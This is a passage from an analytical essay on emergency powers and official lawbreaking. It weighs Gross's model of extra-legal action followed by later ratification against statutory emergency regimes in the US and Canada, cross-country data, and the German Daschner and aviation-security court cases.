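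Like Walzer, Gross opposes writing a ticking-bomb exception into the ban on torture. His legal reason is that judges can interpret people's rights generously if they know that officials could still step outside the law in a real catastrophe. He cites Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu* (1944), the case in which the United States Supreme Court upheld a military order against Japanese Americans. Jackson thought that an unconstitutional order was unlikely to outlast the emergency, but that if a court approved it, the court's reasoning would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official to use.

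Gross borrows another distinction from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The "obvious question" is what we should do, and the "tragic question" is whether any of our options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. In the shopping mall, the answers might be "torture her" and "no". Gross thinks that many people never ask the tragic question, or assume that whatever has the best results must also be morally fine. Walzer doesn't make this mistake, but Gross complains that he stops once he has found the leader guilty. Gross wants to know when a leader who did a necessary wrong may be let off.

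A majority can spare the investigators from prison, but it can't decide whether torturing somebody was wrong. If Walzer is right, they would still be guilty after even the most generous indemnity act. Ratification is more plausibly a decision about penalties, which are the part of Walzer's problem that institutions can address, though Gross sometimes writes as though ratification could justify the act itself.

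### Why the public's answer must be uncertain

Gross relies heavily on officials not knowing whether the public will ratify. Officials sure of approval would have little to lose by breaking the law, and those sure of punishment might let the bomb go off. Officials who are unsure should break the law only when the danger seems to justify the personal risk. Gross expects ratification to become less certain as the wrong gets worse, so torturing a prisoner should take more courage than spending money without permission. He also thinks officials will do less if they know they will have to give reasons in public, including moral ones.

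But uncertainty discourages confession too. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that the public would ratify his breach if he confessed, and no chance if somebody else exposed him. Confessing then carries a 40% chance of punishment, so if the penalty is the same either way, he is safer keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 40%. If concealment doubled the penalty, he would be safer confessing whenever the chance of discovery was above 20%.

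Officials who work in secret may find those odds favorable, since 38 years passed between the Claudy bombing and the official report on it. Gross mentions in a footnote the objection that his model does not prevent officials from overriding the duty to disclose as well. The model therefore needs heavier penalties for hiding a breach than for committing one.

### Locke and Jefferson

The English philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that rulers have a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good without the law's permission and "sometimes even against it". He thought they needed it because legislators can't foresee everything and may be too slow in a crisis. Locke believed the people had tacitly agreed to prerogative, so a ruler who used it well had nothing to answer for. If a ruler abused it, there was no judge on earth to appeal to, and the people's only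 remedy was to revolt.

Locke himself saw one danger in this. He repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty, because worse rulers would use the good princes' actions as precedents.

Gross objects that the people's consent in Locke's account is general and comes before anyone knows what the ruler will do. He prefers the view of Thomas Jefferson, who admired Locke but wanted explicit approval of each act afterwards. Jefferson wrote in 1810 that saving the country was a higher duty than obeying its written laws, but he thought an officer who acted on this duty did so at his own risk. In an earlier letter he compared such an officer to a guardian who makes a good bargain for a child without the authority to do so. Once the child grows up, the guardian has to admit that the child is free to reject the bargain and leave him to deal with the consequences.

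Jefferson wrote that letter in 1803 about his purchase of Louisiana from France. He believed the federal government had no constitutional power to acquire new territory, but he went ahead and expected Congress to ratify the purchase and pay for it, which it did. The purchase is a doubtful example of the model because, as Gross points out, Jefferson admitted the breach privately. He also seems to have been seizing an opportunity more than preventing a disaster.

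A few years later, Jefferson did something closer to what Gross has in mind. The British frigate *Leopard* attacked an American ship, the *Chesapeake*, while Congress was in recess. Jefferson thought war was possible, so he bought munitions with money that Congress had not granted him. He then told Congress and asked for its approval, explaining that the country might have lost opportunities it couldn't get back if he had waited. Members of different parties broadly accepted his reasoning. This was an unusually easy case, though, because Congress was both the body whose rights he had infringed and the one that forgave him.

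### Captain Little and General Jackson

During hostilities between the United States and France, Congress let the president order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams went further and told naval commanders to seize ships sailing from French ports too. Captain George Little of the USS *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish*, a ship under the Danish flag that had left a French port, and the seizure led to a claim for damages.

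In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court made Captain Little pay damages. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first been strongly inclined to excuse Little for following the president's instructions in good faith, but he decided that the instructions couldn't make an unlawful seizure lawful. In January 1807, Congress gave Little money to cover the damages, interest and charges.

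Gross considers this a good example of how illegality and ratification can be kept separate. The judges ruled the seizure illegal, and Congress decided that Little shouldn't have to pay the damages himself. The outcome seems fair, because the ship's claimants were compensated, Little lost no money, and Congress's limits on seizures still stood.

But Little's case is a poor example of dirty hands. As far as the judgment shows, he didn't knowingly break a law to prevent something terrible. He obeyed an order that turned out to be unlawful, and Adams had stretched the law.

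As the general in command at New Orleans in early 1815, Andrew Jackson knowingly ignored a writ of habeas corpus, a court order requiring him to justify holding a prisoner. He then imprisoned Dominick Hall, the judge who had issued it. Jackson was later fined $1,000 for contempt of court and paid the fine himself. President James Madison refused to ratify Jackson's actions. Congress repaid the fine with interest 29 years later.

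Jackson could not have counted on that repayment in 1815, so he took a real risk. The repayment is also weak evidence of what Congress thought about his treatment of the judge. By then he had served two terms as president, and members may have been thinking more about honouring him than about whether he had needed to lock up Hall.

### Lincoln's half-confession

When the American Civil War began in 1861, Congress was not in session. Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army, blockaded Southern ports and allowed the military to hold people without bringing them before a judge. Defending himself to Congress on July 4, he asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted to avoid violating that one. He said he had taken the measures, "whether strictly legal or not", out of public necessity and trusted Congress to ratify them.

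Congress ratified his actions concerning the army and militia about a month later. In 1863 it passed a broader law to protect officials who had acted under his authority. *The Indemnity Act of 1863*, a study of that law, treats such protection as inevitable once civilians are put under military authority. Without it, officers would have faced the usual legal consequences of violating people's rights and injuring them.

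Lincoln came closer than most leaders to doing what Gross asks, but he never quite said that he had broken the law. By 1864 he was arguing that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if they were indispensable for preserving the nation, an argument that Gross's model rules out.

Gross acknowledges that presidents since Lincoln have continued to claim that the Constitution gives them emergency powers, rather than admit that they went beyond it. Claiming that an act was legal is safer for presidents because they can still ask for support if a court disagrees, whereas admitting to a crime concedes part of their opponents' case.

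### How often legislatures say no

The cases of lesser-known officials are better evidence of how often ratification fails than famous ones are. Before the Civil War, federal officers whom the courts had ordered to pay damages could ask Congress to reimburse them through a private bill, a law passed for the benefit of a particular person. *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (Pfander and Hunt, 2010) described reimbursement as relatively routine. *The Myth of Personal Liability* (Pfander, Reinert and Schwartz, 2020) reports that the earlier study found a rate of roughly 60%.

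So legislatures quite often refuse to reimburse officers, or at least fail to agree. An officer with a $1,000 judgment against him and a 60% chance of reimbursement could expect to lose $400 on average, which seems enough to make most people careful. But these officers had been sued over all sorts of official duties, and few of them can have claimed to have saved the nation. A legislature can disappoint an unknown customs officer much more easily than a popular general, so 60% may be too low for leaders who broke the law to prevent a catastrophe.

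The financial risk to officials has since almost disappeared, at least in the cases researchers have counted. Pfander and colleagues examined 171 successful cases, closed between 2007 and 2017, that included claims that federal prison staff had violated people's constitutional rights. Staff or their insurers contributed in only eight, paying about $61,000 (0.32%) of the more than $18.9 million that the claimants received. Nearly all the rest came from a general Treasury fund, so the prison service paid little from its own budget either.

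Gross knew in 2003 that the government reimbursed its officials almost automatically. He replied that this was still a kind of ratification, and that individual liability remained a sensible way to deter abuses. That may be true in principle, but liability can't deter much if officials hardly ever pay anything. They might still fear losing a job or a reputation, which payment records don't show. But financial ratification has become so predictable that it no longer involves the uncertainty Gross relies on.

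Victims can also be worse off today than in the nineteenth century. Judges then usually decided whether an officer had broken the law and left Congress to decide who should bear the cost. The claimants to the *Flying Fish*, for example, got both a ruling that the seizure was illegal and compensation. Pfander and Hunt note that judges today often avoid deciding whether the act was legal. According to *Federal Tort Liability After Egbert v. Boule*, gaps in modern law leave some people injured by federal officials with no remedy against either the officials or the government.

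### Governor Eyre

Little's private bill repaid him after a court had ruled against him, whereas British indemnity acts usually stopped people from suing officials at all. The Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey called this the legalisation of illegality. He nevertheless thought that indemnity acts were compatible with the rule of law, because officials who exceeded their powers in a crisis remained liable until Parliament chose to protect them. They couldn't be sure beforehand that it would, or how much it would forgive. Gross makes much the same argument about uncertainty.

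Events in Jamaica make Dicey's view look optimistic. In October 1865, a protest by Black Jamaicans at the Morant Bay courthouse turned into a fight with the militia, and about 25 people died. The governor, Edward Eyre, declared martial law in the surrounding county. Over the following weeks, government forces killed more than 400 people, flogged about 600 and burned about 1,000 homes. Eyre had George William Gordon, a member of the colonial assembly and one of his critics, arrested in Kingston, where martial law did not apply. Gordon was taken to Morant Bay, tried by a military court and hanged.

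The Jamaican legislature passed an indemnity act covering the suppression of the rising. Colonial laws needed the governor's assent, so Eyre, as governor, approved the act that protected him.

The British government removed Eyre from office after a royal commission praised his prompt response but condemned the length of martial law and the severity of the punishments. A committee led by the philosopher John Stuart Mill then tried to have him prosecuted for murder, but he never faced a trial jury. Alexander Phillips, a Jamaican, sued him in England for assault and false imprisonment. In *Phillips v Eyre* (1870), the judges held that the Jamaican indemnity act defeated the claim, even though Eyre had helped make it. In 1872 the House of Commons voted to pay Eyre's legal expenses.

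Eyre and Little both had public money to cover their costs. Congress paid for Little's wrong after the claimants had won, but the Jamaican legislature cancelled Phillips's claim before any court could decide whether Eyre had wronged him. Much of what happened in Jamaica was not justified. But if even a justified wrong leaves a debt to the victim, as Nozick and Feinberg argued, then a legislature has no more right to cancel that debt than the hiker's friends have to excuse her from paying for the cabin.

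Gross says that ratification need not prevent victims from getting compensation. It would be better to make compensation a condition of ratification. A legislature could protect an official from ruin and still let victims sue the government.

### Who gets to ratify

The people harmed by an emergency measure rarely get to decide whether to forgive it. If the 400 people detained to stop a plot and the million people it threatened all voted on an indemnity act, the detainees would be outnumbered 2,500 to one. The victims often have no vote at all. The *Flying Fish* sailed under a foreign flag, and very few Black Jamaicans could vote in 1865. President George W. Bush's order of November 2001 on military tribunals for terrorism suspects applied only to non-citizens.

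Gross cites the legal scholar Henry Monaghan's warning that the political process will almost always support popular conduct by a president, even when it sacrifices an individual or a small minority. Gross answers that people in a democracy with long-established rights will be suspicious of officials who break the law in their name. He also hopes that a public decision will make citizens take responsibility, since nobody could later claim not to have known. He considers barring the public from ratifying violations of some rights, but worries that this would be inconsistent with leaving the decision to the people.

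His answer gives voters a good reason to feel responsible for what they approve, but no reason for the 400 detainees to accept the result. The voters may be entitled to decide whether the minister who ordered the detention keeps her job, but they can't forgive her on the detainees' behalf.

### Law-free zones

In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues that governments should meet emergencies within the rule of law, and that judges and legislators should cooperate to make this possible. He objects to acting outside the law, as Gross's model allows, because he thinks this abandons legal control too early and leaves people without the law's protection where they most need it.

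Dyzenhaus connects this to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt wrote in 1922 that no norm applies to chaos, and that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. If law can't govern a real emergency, it seems to follow that whoever holds power may do anything.

Gross agrees with Schmitt that nobody can write rules in advance for every possible catastrophe, but he rejects Schmitt's conclusion that the person who declares the exception can suspend the law. In Gross's model, the law still applies, the official has broken it, and other people decide what happens to him. This difference is important in theory, but in practice it depends on whether those people are free to refuse approval. Eyre's assent to his own indemnity shows how the difference can disappear.

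Gross also thinks that having to break the law knowingly restrains leaders. If a minister's lawyers tell her that a brutal interrogation method is legal, she has little reason to hesitate, but if they tell her that it is a crime and she could go to prison, she will probably want much better evidence about the bomb. This is a good argument against lawyers who stretch the law to suit the government. It has less force against Dyzenhaus, who also wants legal limits to bind her but doesn't want to tell her that she may ignore them.

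Critics also worry about the example officials set. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1928 that a government which breaks the law "breeds contempt for law". Gross accepts that lawbreaking can become a habit, but he thinks an official who admits breaking a rule acknowledges that it still stands, unlike one who reinterprets it. The historical cases can't settle this because so few of them include a full and prompt admission.

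He concedes that his model sets no limit on what a frightened public might approve. He thinks no other model could save such a public either, and quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who said that once liberty dies in people's hearts, no constitution, law or court can save it. But people who still care about liberty can be frightened for a few months, and during that time a court may save detainees from a decision that the public later regrets.

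## Emergency powers written into law, and what cross-country data show

Gross wants officials to break the law openly in a catastrophe and ask for forgiveness afterwards. Legislators could instead pass a law in advance that gives officials extra powers in an emergency, usually with conditions and a time limit. A leader who stays within those limits breaks no law and so doesn't need forgiveness from Congress or Parliament.

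Machiavelli told princes how not to be good, but in his *Discourses* (book I, chapter 34) he advised republics to avoid unconstitutional means. He argued that such means may do good at the time, but once people are used to seeing the constitution broken for good ends, somebody will break it for bad ends and offer the same excuse. He also thought that a republic's normal procedures are too slow for sudden dangers because officials have to consult one another, so a republic without a lawful way to act quickly must either break its laws or risk ruin by keeping them.

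His model was the Roman dictatorship. In a crisis, a consul appointed a dictator who could act without consulting anyone. The dictator served for six months at most and couldn't abolish the Senate or rewrite the constitution. Some people blamed the office for Julius Caesar's tyranny, since Caesar held the title. Machiavelli replied that a man with Caesar's power would have found another title if that one had not existed.

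Machiavelli feared that later officials would copy unlawful acts, while Justice Jackson, whom Gross cites, feared that they would copy acts a court had approved. Neither man had much data to support his prediction.

### Rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a modern version of the Roman arrangement for use after terrorist attacks. A president or prime minister could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to control the committees that oversee the emergency, and the government to compensate innocent people it detained.

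In a legislature of 100 members, a governing party with 55 seats could start an emergency by itself. After about ten weeks, it would need five votes from other parties to continue it, and after about six and a half months, any 21 members could end it.

The later votes matter most because legislators are frightened at first. Gross observes in *Emergency's Challenges* (2020) that people rally behind their government in a crisis and parliaments often just approve what it wants. Six months later, the government would have to persuade people who are calmer and may dislike it.

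If the danger does last for a year, a fifth of the legislature could use Ackerman's plan to take away powers that the country still needs. The plan's rising majorities apply only to emergency powers, so the party with 55 seats could avoid them by putting the same powers into an ordinary statute, where they would never expire.

### American emergencies

The United States has a different kind of time limit, under which a national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four and set the one-year limit in the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

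Presidents usually renew national emergencies. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 and Donald Trump continued in November 2025. In September 2026 Trump also renewed the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks, its 25th annual renewal in a row (Zhang, 2026). The title of The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a recent total of 48, but the total changes often. According to The Spokesman-Review, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, and Trump has declared them much faster since then. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) added one in August.

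Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses. After the Supreme Court ruled against this kind of vote in 1983, Congress changed the law so that the president can veto a resolution ending an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two thirds required.

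This is nearly the reverse of Ackerman's design. If all 435 members of the House vote, 146 can keep an emergency in force even if everyone else in Congress wants it to end, whereas under Ackerman's final rule 88 could end one.

Most of the 48 emergencies support economic sanctions against foreigners, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. But a deadline that one person can extend with a signature is hardly a limit, and the powers remain available for other uses. In 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Diamond (2026) quotes this warning in *One Emergency After Another* and argues that Congress and the courts should rein in the president. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to start soon.

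### Canada's conditions

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988), a much stricter law, replaced the *War Measures Act*, which had given governments very wide powers in both world wars and again in 1970, after kidnappings by Quebec separatists.

Under the new Act, a national emergency must be urgent, critical and temporary. It must either seriously endanger Canadians in a way that a province can't handle or seriously threaten the government's ability to protect the country's sovereignty, security and territory. It must also be something that no other Canadian law is adequate to deal with. For a public order emergency, the cabinet must also have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to national security, as defined in the law governing Canada's intelligence service.

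A public order emergency lasts 30 days unless the government extends it. Ministers must give Parliament their reasons within seven sitting days, and a vote against the emergency in either the House of Commons or the Senate ends it at once. Twenty members of the Commons or ten senators can force a further vote at any time. The government must respect the Charter of Rights and Freedoms throughout, and it may not detain citizens or permanent residents because of their race, religion or ethnic origin.

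The Act also requires the government to set up an inquiry within 60 days of the end of the emergency, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days. Nobody can sue ministers or officials personally for what they did in good faith, but people can still sue the government. A minister must pay reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers loss or injury because of the emergency measures, and dissatisfied claimants can appeal to a judge.

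Claimants don't have to show that the government acted unlawfully. In this respect their claim is like the cabin owner's in Feinberg's example. The clause also avoids the problem in Governor Eyre's case, since victims can still claim when the official is protected.

However, people who take the money must sign away their right to sue the government over the measures. A Canadian who needs money quickly may therefore have to give up the chance of a court ruling like the one against Captain Little.

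### Nine days in 2022

For 34 years no government used the Act. In January 2022, protesters drove hundreds of trucks and other vehicles to Ottawa to oppose COVID-19 rules, including a new vaccination requirement for truckers who crossed the border. They blocked the centre of the city for weeks, and other protesters blocked border crossings. On February 14, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency.

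The regulations banned assemblies likely to lead to a breach of the peace through serious disruption, and made it a crime to travel to them or help pay for them. Another order required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, the police gave financial institutions information about some 57 people and organizations, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts. The police arrested 196 people in Ottawa and removed 115 vehicles. The Commons approved the emergency on February 21, and the government ended it two days later, before the Senate voted.

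The compulsory inquiry reported in February 2023. The commissioner, Justice Paul Rouleau, found that the government had met the Act's very high threshold, though he did so "with reluctance", in the words of Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024). He blamed failures of policing and of cooperation between governments, and made 56 recommendations.

In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the decision to declare an emergency had been unreasonable. In January 2026 three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) explains in its summary that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that national security was under threat or that existing laws were inadequate. The regulations violated freedom of expression because they criminalized even protesters who did not breach the peace. The order to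 the banks violated the right against unreasonable searches because it required them to hand over customers' information without a warrant.

The government's best evidence of serious violence was a cache of guns and ammunition that police had seized at Coutts, a border town in Alberta. The judges thought this and vague reports of harassment and assault were "insufficient", according to Canadian Lawyer's *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*. The seizure also showed that police could act effectively with their ordinary powers. They had arrested eleven people at Coutts on the day the government declared the emergency, and had reopened the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest border crossing, the day before.

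In October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). If the government wins, the protesters' accounts will have been frozen lawfully after all.

### What the Canadian case adds

The inquiry made disclosure under the Act much stronger than in Gross's model, which depends on officials confessing. On the night before the declaration, the head of the national police wrote to a minister's chief of staff that the police had not yet used all the tools available to them, but she never got to tell the cabinet's crisis group. The intelligence service had never assessed the protests as a threat to national security under the law that governs it. Lawyers for two civil liberties groups presented documents and testimony from the inquiry about both facts in court. The government lost partly because of evidence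 that the Act had forced into public view.

A government can still influence an inquiry into its own conduct. Alford (2023) complains that the cabinet widened this inquiry to cover online misinformation, which drew attention away from whether the emergency was lawful. iNFOnews reports that Rouleau acknowledged his instructions did not explicitly ask him to decide whether using the Act was justified. He recommended requiring future governments to hand over all the information and advice that ministers received.

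Timing is a more serious problem. The emergency lasted nine days, but the first ruling took almost two years and the appeal almost four. This was far quicker than in the Claudy case, but still too late to help anyone who couldn't pay the rent in February 2022. The rulings are more useful to people affected by the next emergency. They are also unusual, because judges in countries with English-style law have mostly deferred to governments that declare emergencies, as Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) points out.

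The Act also gives leaders little reason to think about guilt. The Canadian government has argued at every stage that its measures were targeted, proportional and lawful. On Walzer's view, a lawful measure can still wrong people, but a leader who can rely on a statute will naturally talk about whether he met its conditions. If the Supreme Court rules in the government's favour, ministers will probably take the ruling as proof that they did nothing wrong. The compensation clause is better in this respect, since it treats people's losses as something to make good even when the measures were lawful.

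### Temporary measures that stay

Canada's emergency ended quickly, but Gross thinks most governments find it hard to give up emergency powers. He dismisses expiry dates and renewal votes as "mere bumps on the otherwise smooth road" to making such powers normal. In *Chaos and Rules*, he also warned of "increasing dosages", meaning that people get used to one measure and governments then adopt a stronger one.

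Britain's anti-terrorism laws show how temporary emergency powers can become permanent. In November 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament took two days to pass the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge. The Act was supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until 2000, when it passed a permanent law.

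Emergency rules can spread to people who have nothing to do with the emergency, as happened with limits on the right to silence. In 1988 the British government changed the law in Northern Ireland so that courts could hold a defendant's silence against him. For example, if he gave an alibi at trial that he had not mentioned to the police, the court could treat this as a sign that he had made it up. Ministers presented the change as a way to fight terrorism, but it also applied to ordinary crimes such as shoplifting. In 1994 Parliament introduced much the same rules in England and Wales, and they are still in force.

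This example is a little less damning than it looks, because an official committee had recommended similar rules for England as early as 1972, and critics had blocked them. The idea of limiting the right to silence didn't come from the conflict in Northern Ireland, but the conflict probably made it easier to introduce. After six years there, the rules no longer seemed extraordinary.

Johnson (2026), in *Permanent Emergency*, describes how France declared a 12-day emergency after the Paris attacks of 2015 that ended up lasting two years. Just before it expired, parliament wrote several of its powers permanently into ordinary law, including the power to restrict people's movements without a warrant. Israel has kept renewing the emergency it declared in 1948. Johnson concludes that constitutions have careful rules for beginning an emergency but not for ending one, and prefers Germany's approach,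 which has four kinds of emergency, each with its own rules.

These stories show that temporary measures can become permanent, but not how often they do, because writers have less reason to discuss laws that lapsed than laws that stayed. Comparing many countries can partly correct for this bias.

### Comparing countries

About nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared these provisions around the world, scoring each constitution on matters such as who can declare an emergency, who has to approve it and what extra powers the executive gains.

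*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) examined whether constitutional emergency powers help when a natural disaster strikes, using regressions to adjust for the severity of each disaster. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Governments also did more damage to basic human rights where an emergency was easier to declare.

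The result on deaths surprised the researchers. They thought the most likely explanation was that some governments use a disaster as an excuse to gain power instead of concentrating on the rescue. That is only a guess, because governments with wide legal powers may also be worse at building safe houses and running hospitals, which could also explain the result. The finding about human rights is easier to believe and supports strict conditions like Canada's.

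In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, using expert ratings of each country's political institutions. They found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. For example, if a democracy's usual chance of decline were 4% a year, it would be 7% under a state of emergency. Most democracies would still avoid decline, but the difference would matter a great deal over a long emergency.

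The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a different kind of test, because nearly every government faced the same danger at about the same time. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Edgell, Lachapelle, Lührmann and colleagues (2021) recorded violations of democratic standards by governments in 144 countries between March and December 2020. These included emergency measures without a time limit, attacks on press freedom and restrictions on the legislature. Countries with more violations did not have lower COVID-19 death rates. Repressive governments may have hidden some deaths, but that would have lowered their reported death rates, so it can't explain why no benefit appeared.

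In *The Bound Executive*, Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg (2021) found that ordinary checks on power survived the pandemic in many countries, where courts, legislatures and regional governments continued to limit what national leaders could do.

### Leaders who would have abused power anyway

Machiavelli's remark about Caesar points to the main difficulty with these studies. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy have more reason to declare emergencies, so democracy may decline after their declarations even if the emergencies themselves do no harm.

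Suppose 20 of 100 democracies have leaders inclined to abuse power. Each year, democracy has a 10% chance of declining in those 20 countries and a 2% chance in the other 80. Declaring an emergency doesn't change either figure, but ten of the 20 leaders inclined to abuse power declare one, compared with ten of the other 80. The average chance of decline is 6% in the 20 countries with emergencies and 3% in the 80 without. An observer who didn't know the leaders' intentions would conclude that emergencies double the risk.

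That is a bigger difference than the 75% that Lührmann and Rooney found, so in principle leaders' intentions could account for all of their result. Researchers can adjust for things like a country's wealth, past conflicts and earlier level of democracy, but nobody has a good measure of what a president secretly wants. Wars and coups cause a similar problem, because either can lead to an emergency and also damage democracy.

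Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of disasters is less exposed to this problem. Leaders can't choose when an earthquake strikes, and most inherit a constitution that other people wrote. But countries with a history of strong rulers may have written constitutions to suit those rulers, so the study doesn't avoid the problem entirely.

The design of the law matters even if emergencies merely give abusive leaders an opportunity. Caesar might have ruled under another title, but a modern president who has to persuade 60% of a legislature will find some abuses harder than one who only has to sign a renewal. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it.

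The studies also can't show whether legalized powers are better than the extra-legal action that Gross recommends. They compare countries with and without emergencies, or with stronger and weaker emergency provisions. Hardly any leaders have openly broken the law and then waited for the public's verdict, so there are too few cases for a similar comparison. The table therefore relies on the historical cases and the design of each approach as well as the data.

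| | Powers granted in advance | Extra-legal action with later approval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast once the government declares an emergency, though it may have to consult others first | Immediate, unless officials hesitate because they fear punishment |
| Disclosure | The law can require published reasons and an inquiry, but ministers may shape the inquiry | Depends on officials confessing, when hiding the act may be safer |
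| Limits | Conditions, deadlines and courts; weak if a leader can renew the powers alone | The ordinary law still forbids the act, but nothing limits what the public may approve |
| Victims' remedies | The law can guarantee compensation, as Canada's does, though claimants there give up the right to sue | Victims can sue unless an indemnity act stops them |
| Effect on later cases | Powers can spread into ordinary law, but court rulings can also narrow them | Machiavelli expected bad leaders to copy the example; Gross expects the rule to survive an honest admission |

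## Court cases on officials who pleaded necessity

Officials tried for breaking the law in an emergency often plead necessity, a criminal defence for people who commit a crime to prevent a greater harm. German and Israeli judges have disagreed about whether it can cover someone who threatens or hurts a prisoner. In the United States, CIA lawyers considered the defence before the agency's interrogations began, but nobody in the programme has had to use it at a criminal trial.

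### The threat in Frankfurt

On September 27, 2002, a law student named Magnus Gäfgen lured Jakob von Metzler, the eleven-year-old son of a Frankfurt banking family, into his flat and suffocated him. He then demanded a million euros from the parents as though the boy were still alive. The police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him on September 30. He told them other kidnappers were holding Jakob in a hut by a lake.

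Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, thought Jakob might soon die of hunger and cold. That evening and the next morning, he ordered his officers three times to inflict pain on Gäfgen to find out where Jakob was. His department heads resisted each time, and proposed more questioning and a meeting between Gäfgen and Jakob's family. Daschner then went to a detective, Ortwin Ennigkeit, who told Gäfgen that a specialist was coming by helicopter to cause him intolerable pain. A police doctor had agreed to supervise. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body after about ten minutes.

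The police had the right man and he quickly told the truth, two things critics of the ticking-bomb scenario say officials can't count on, but it was too late to save anyone.

Daschner wrote a note for the police file the same day, explaining what he had ordered and why. Few officials have come closer to the prompt disclosure that Gross recommends. In December 2004 a Frankfurt court convicted Ennigkeit of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to it. The judges rejected the necessity defence because German law protects human dignity absolutely, so they could not weigh Gäfgen's dignity against Jakob's life.

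The court did consider Jakob's life when it chose the sentences. Both men had wanted only to save him, they were exhausted, and Daschner had admitted what he did. But Daschner had been giving such orders since the previous evening, and he had put Gäfgen's murder conviction at risk. The court fined Daschner €10,800 and Ennigkeit €3,600 but suspended both fines, so neither man had to pay unless he committed another offence during his probation.

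This partly resembles Walzer's view. The judges respected Daschner's motive but still found him guilty, and they looked closely at what he had done, as Walzer hoped people would when choosing a penalty. But the penalty was very light. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, complained in *Mildes Urteil im Fall Daschner ist falsches Signal* ("Mild Sentence in the Daschner Case Is the Wrong Signal") that the court had treated threatened torture as a trifle. Much of the public probably disagreed. The legal scholar Stefan Braum, in *Erosionen der Menschenwürde* ("Erosions of Human Dignity"), thought that perhaps most people approved of the threat as a necessary exception.

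### Why the European court objected

Gäfgen received a life sentence for murder. The German courts excluded everything he had said before his trial but allowed the evidence those statements had led to, including the body. He confessed again in court. He then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not made up for the threat.

In 2008 a panel of the European Court of Human Rights decided by six votes to one that the officers' convictions were enough redress. Two years later the court's Grand Chamber overruled the panel. It accepted that the police had been trying to save a child, but held that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not severe enough to be torture. It called the fines "almost token" and thought they would not deter officers in future crises. The court normally expects governments to dismiss officers convicted of ill-treatment, but Daschner had moved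 to the state interior ministry and later headed the police headquarters for technology, logistics and administration. Gäfgen's claim for compensation had also made no real progress in more than three years.

The Grand Chamber agreed that this case differed from those in which officers commit brutal acts and try to hide them, for which it would have expected prison sentences. Some of its judges dissented because they thought the convictions were sufficient. The Frankfurt court had similarly reasoned that convicting the officers made clear that such orders were illegal. Yet in March 2006, more than a year after the convictions became final, the Frankfurt police headquarters still denied in the compensation case that Ennigkeit's conduct amounted to coercion or a breach of his duties. So the ruling had not convinced the officers' own force, and the majority was probably right that a conviction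 without real consequences is a weak deterrent.

In August 2011 a Frankfurt court awarded Gäfgen just over €3,000. He had asked for at least €10,000. *Killer compensated* (Connor, 2011) reports that a police union found the award "emotionally difficult to endure" and said it should not deter officers from intensive questioning. SHINE's *Killer gets damages over threat by police* reports that the court rejected his claim of mental trauma and ordered him to pay most of the trial costs. He may therefore have gained very little. Nick would deny repair to victims who, like Gäfgen, created the emergency themselves. German law still allowed him compensation, because a murderer keeps his right not to be tortured.

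### The minister who said he would do it anyway

In 2005 Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to crash it into people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as "mere objects" to save other people.

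The law's defenders had argued that the passengers would die soon in any case. The judges answered that people are entitled to the same protection however little time they have left. They also doubted that officials could know the passengers were doomed; a minister would usually have to act on suspicion. Pilots' and cabin crews' organizations had told the court that fighter pilots could see very little of what was happening on board, and that the situation could change within seconds.

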